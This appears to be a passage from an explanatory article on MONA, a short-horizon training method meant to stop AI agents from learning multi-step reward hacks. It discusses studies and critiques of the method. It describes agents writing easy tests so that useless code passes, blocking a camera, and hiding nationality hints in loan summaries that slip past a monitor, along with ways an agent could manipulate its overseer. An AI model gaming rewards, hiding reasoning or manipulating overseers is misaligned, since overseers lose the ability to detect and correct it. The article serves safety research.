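The overseer makes a forecast for each action without seeing what the action eventually leads to. Training rewards each action based only on its own forecast, so it gives the agent no reason to use one action to win the overseer's approval for later ones.

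Suppose that in the prime-number task, ten correct tests earn 1 whether they are easy or thorough. After easy tests, a useless one-line function earns 0.9. After thorough tests, the agent needs a longer, correct function, which earns 0.6 because of a penalty for length. The reward that training counts when it judges the tests is then:

| Training method | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
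| Ordinary, with γ = 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| One step, no approval | 1 | 1 |
| MONA, overseer forecasts 0.3 for easy tests and 0.7 for thorough ones | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| MONA, overseer can't tell them apart and forecasts 0.7 for both | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The last row explains most of MONA's appeal. Even if the overseer misses the problem, the agent has no reason to prefer easy tests. Under ordinary training, the overseer would have to notice the easy tests and penalise them by more than 0.3.

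A tie gives the agent no incentive to write thorough tests, though. If it writes easy ones out of habit, this overseer won't correct it. The useless function then earns more reward than a correct one in the second step, so one-step training reinforces writing the useless function.

The approval in the language-model experiments was about as crude as in the last row. One task used the score for correct test answers, and the other used the penalty for mentioning nationality. The researchers treat both as approval because they relate only indirectly to the final goal.

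A designer can also let the agent optimise over M steps and have the overseer's forecast take over from there:

rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹·rₜ₊ₘ₋₁ + approval at the end of the M steps

Setting M = 1 gives MONA, and letting M cover the whole episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning. With a larger M, the overseer has less to foresee, but training can also reinforce longer exploits.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can outperform the expert whose judgement it relies on. Suppose the approval for each action equals what the expert would earn afterwards. If the expert's usual action would bring a total of 5, and another action earns 2 now and leaves the expert able to earn 4, the agent takes the other action because its total is 6. An agent that makes such improvements at every step does at least as well as the expert from any starting point.

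This agent can still miss plans that need several unfamiliar moves in a row. The expert wouldn't make the later moves, so the first move gets a low forecast. Exploits that the expert wouldn't complete get low forecasts for the same reason.

A second proof shows that a one-step agent behaves optimally if the approval equals the best achievable later reward. When the reward is flawed, approval calculated this way can teach the agent to exploit the flaw. In Camera Dropbox, for example, it would teach the agent to block the camera, because doing so leads to the best achievable reward.

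### Ways to build approval

MONA's safety depends on where the forecast comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six options, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer predicts how much the action would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent learns only steps that the overseer could build on |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent can make an action look more useful than it is |
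| The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee that an exploit will score well without reporting it as an exploit |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Training can reinforce any exploit that works in the simulator |
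| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer repeats the calculations of ordinary training | The result is the same as ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The first is safer, but it requires an overseer who could finish the task. People can often judge a plan they couldn't have devised or carried out themselves.

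The third option shows that a more accurate forecast can be less safe. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hints at nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the prediction and approve of the summary without learning about the hint.

The exploit came back in the loan experiment with simulated outcomes, which tested something close to the fourth option, with a frozen model in place of the overseer. The frozen model's approval had brought the later reward back into that single step. The agent couldn't develop a code with its later self, but it could still influence the frozen model through the tone of the summary.

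Showing the overseer some of an action's consequences may be harmless. For agents that use a computer, Rohin Shah has suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens. Shah considers this safe and expects it to prevent many simple errors. The overseer might still approve opening a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, but the agent could go back, and the overseer could then approve clicking the booking link.

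Overseers can also spend much longer on forecasts during training than is practical while an agent is in use. They could ask the agent to explain why each action is a good idea before judging it. This might improve the forecasts, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it could make single-step exploits more likely, since a persuasive explanation can earn approval for a bad action.

### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

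In practice, a trained model would probably make many of the forecasts. Heath made a first attempt to test this in Camera Dropbox, starting from data the original researchers released. After ordinary training, the agent behaved as intended in 7.7% of cases. With one-step training and perfect approval, it did so in 99.9% of cases and never used the exploit. Heath read these numbers from the released files and did not retrain the agents at full length, so they are not an independent replication.

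For the new experiments, Heath trained two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that the agent would behave as intended, and the other the probability that it would use the exploit. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and failed at the task the rest of the time.

That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath points out, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. One of the classifiers also learned from examples labelled as exploits, an advantage that a real overseer may lack, since MONA is meant to prevent exploits that the overseer can't recognise.

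### What a short horizon costs

MONA does not prevent single-step exploits, and it requires a forecast for every step. A person who spent one minute on each step of a 2,347-step *SWE-Marathon* task would need 39 hours to assess a single attempt, and training requires many attempts. Larger steps would reduce the work but leave more room for an exploit within each step. Farquhar and colleagues warn that for agents far more capable than people, the safe step size might be very short, and it is uncertain how short.

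The agent also loses good strategies that no overseer foresees. A human overseer would probably have predicted a poor result from AlphaGo's Move 37. Losing such moves would only make a Go agent weaker, but when the reward is flawed, an agent that gives up strategies nobody understands gives up exploits as well as discoveries.

Many tasks don't depend on such discoveries. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve Python problems in up to three turns. In each turn, the model writes a complete program and sees its results on public tests. Their method, μCode, first trains a scoring model to judge each program without considering earlier turns. It then finds the highest-scoring program for each problem and trains the language model to write that program at every turn, without passing credit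 from later turns to earlier ones.

The researchers justify this by calling the task "one-step recoverable", meaning that the model can still write a correct program in the next turn, whatever it wrote before. They prove that in such tasks the worst-case loss from imperfect imitation grows in proportion to the number of turns. It can grow with the square of that number in tasks where mistakes are permanent.

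The results were mixed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two standard sets, MBPP and HumanEval, with one candidate program per turn. Multi-STaR is a baseline that trains the model on complete successful attempts.

| | 1B model, MBPP | 1B model, HumanEval | 8B model, MBPP | 8B model, HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
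| μCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |

μCode beat Multi-STaR in three of the four comparisons, but did worse than the starting model in two. When the models wrote five candidates per turn and the scoring model helped choose among them, μCode led Multi-STaR by 2 to 3 points with the smaller model and roughly matched it with the larger one.

The experiment shows that one-step rewards can train a useful multi-turn agent when each turn offers a new chance to succeed. The figures don't directly measure how much a short horizon reduces performance, because Jain and colleagues did not compare μCode with reinforcement learning over all three turns. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training set contained only 374 problems.

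But such tasks also need the least protection from multi-step exploits. If a program's score depends only on the problem and the program, nothing the agent did earlier can raise it. When an agent writes its own tests, an early action can raise a later score, and the argument for μCode no longer applies.

One-step rewards can also hurt performance when later results depend on early work, as Baronio and colleagues found with code for graphics processors. An approval reward might have helped there, but only if the overseer could tell which weak drafts were promising.

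### Advice and practice since 2025

Farquhar and colleagues introduced MONA in early 2025 but did not recommend it for the systems of that time. They thought the risks were still limited and that developers could detect exploits and change the reward to stop them. That approach works only while overseers can tell that something has gone wrong and can fix it before it does serious damage.

The researchers' one recommendation for current systems was that developers who include a monitor's score in the reward should avoid optimising over the full episode unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning, such as the hints in the loan summaries.

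The view that risks were limited is now more outdated than the rest of the advice. Shah wrote in early 2025 that there wasn't much serious reward hacking, let alone the multi-step kind. By August 2026, OpenAI had described training runs that rewarded cheating, at least one of which probably involved a multi-step exploit.

Published practice has nevertheless stayed close to ordinary reinforcement learning, usually with a discount factor of 1. OpenAI has patched known exploits, an approach Farquhar and colleagues also advised for current systems.

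Developers often train chatbots by having people rate single replies and rewarding the model for each reply's rating. In an update three months after publishing MONA, the researchers acknowledged that this is already similar to their method. The main difference is that MONA can also use rewards from the environment, over one step or several.

### Far-sighted agents from short-horizon training

Critics of short-horizon training question how much safety it provides. Richard Ngo, whose 2020 criticism Farquhar and colleagues cite, showed that any one-step training signal has an equivalent for an agent with a long horizon. If S is the score for each action, including any approval, the equivalent reward is

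r = S(this action) − γ·(highest S available at the next step)

In the prime-number example with the discerning overseer, thorough tests score 1.7 and the best function that follows them scores 0.6. With γ = 1, the equivalent reward for the thorough tests is 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1. Easy tests score 1.3 and the best function that follows them scores 0.9, so their equivalent reward is 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4. An ordinary agent that adds the equivalent reward for the tests to the score for the function gets 1.7 for the thorough route and 1.3 for the easy one, the same amounts that the one-step agent receives for its tests alone.

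A short horizon therefore isn't safe on its own. If the overseer approves of whatever leads to the most reward, a one-step agent benefits from working out long plans just as an ordinary agent does. Ngo also objects on practical grounds that, to give useful approval, the overseer must predict consequences that an ordinary agent could discover by trying things. For example, someone training an ordinary agent to give speeches can wait for the audience's reaction, but an overseer who must judge the draft has to guess how the audience will react.

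Ngo also argued that an overseer good enough to make these predictions might be open to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished novel would contain pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If it does so in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade the overseer before the agent has written it.

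Shah accepted the equivalence but disagreed about its importance, because people make different mistakes when approving actions than when writing rewards. In the boat race, for example, a person judging each steering action would probably have disapproved of the circling. Shah also expected overseers to have help from other AI systems, so that together they would remain more capable than the agent.

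The loan experiments support part of each position. Approval based on outcomes brought the exploit back, as Ngo's argument predicts, while approval that ignored outcomes prevented it. But the overseer needed very little foresight to train the honest loan agents. Ngo's doubts are about agents that have to find new strategies on hard tasks, and nobody has yet shown that an overseer can train such an agent without predicting consequences in detail.

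Selection outside the training algorithm can also favour behaviour that increases later reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so the intended behaviour was to ignore the next step and defect.

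Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method did defect. The researchers then trained populations of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer program replaced the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and randomly changed the learning rates. In large populations with short intervals, agents often learned to cooperate, even though γ was still 0 for every agent. The outer program was comparing agents whose scores already reflected the results of their earlier choices.

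This could happen even when the program compared scores after every step. Suppose five agents are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It gains 0.5 immediately, so the program copies it over another agent, which then gains 0.5 too. Soon their own past defections lower both agents' scores to −0.5, while the three cooperators still score 0. The program then starts to replace the defectors.

Carlsmith describes Q-learning agents that cooperated without any outer program, but only when the researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. With this setup, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and without it they always learned to defect.

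Krueger and colleagues partly solved the problem by moving each agent to a different copy of the game at every step. Another agent then received the benefit of its cooperation, and cooperation mostly disappeared. In populations of ten with a comparison after every step, it still occurred up to 20% of the time. The method also failed in a simulated news recommender, where the same kind of selection made predictions more accurate but changed readers' interests faster and further.

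Developers also select among agents. A team might train several with one-step rewards and release whichever scores best on complete tasks, so the choice depends partly on the later rewards that training was meant to exclude. The search program in *SpecBench* similarly kept a fake compiler because of its score. Choosing among a few finished agents should exert much less pressure than repeated selection from a population of 1,000, but it could still favour an agent that had found an exploit by chance.

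Long-range aims can also come from pretraining or from the character that developers give a model. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might use multi-step exploits that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Approval could add to the problem, because it rewards actions for serving distant ends. Carlsmith argues that goals reaching beyond the episode are more likely when episodes are long, and also when short episodes are designed to produce long-term optimisation.

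Farquhar and colleagues reply that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. Krueger and colleagues make a similar distinction between hiding an incentive and prohibiting a behaviour. For example, an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident, since it has no incentive to preserve them either.

The reply answers the criticism that the claims for MONA are too strong, but it also means that developers can't rely on MONA alone and would still need to look for exploits that come from other sources. Even so, removing the incentive can help an agent unlearn an exploit, as it did in Camera Dropbox.

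### Restricting long-term planners by law

MONA leaves the choice of horizon to developers. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments limit that choice by prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist control, and that tests of the most capable ones are unlikely to reveal this incentive.

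MONA would allow developers to build agents that carry out long plans, provided the foresight comes from an overseer. Whether the proposed law would ban such an agent depends on how it defines a long-term planner. A definition based on training would be fairly easy to check, because developers know the discount factor (γ) and episode length they used. But the prisoner's dilemma experiment shows that a developer could set γ to 0 and still select for long-range behaviour. A definition based on behaviour would cover that case, but regulators would have to rely on the kind of testing that Cohen and colleagues distrust.

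*Position* (2025) argues that regulation should depend on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously. Regulators could observe these sequences without knowing how a developer trained the agent. But the length of a sequence is closer to task length than to the optimisation horizon. An agent trained one step at a time can work alone for thousands of steps, and the test-writing exploit needed only two steps.
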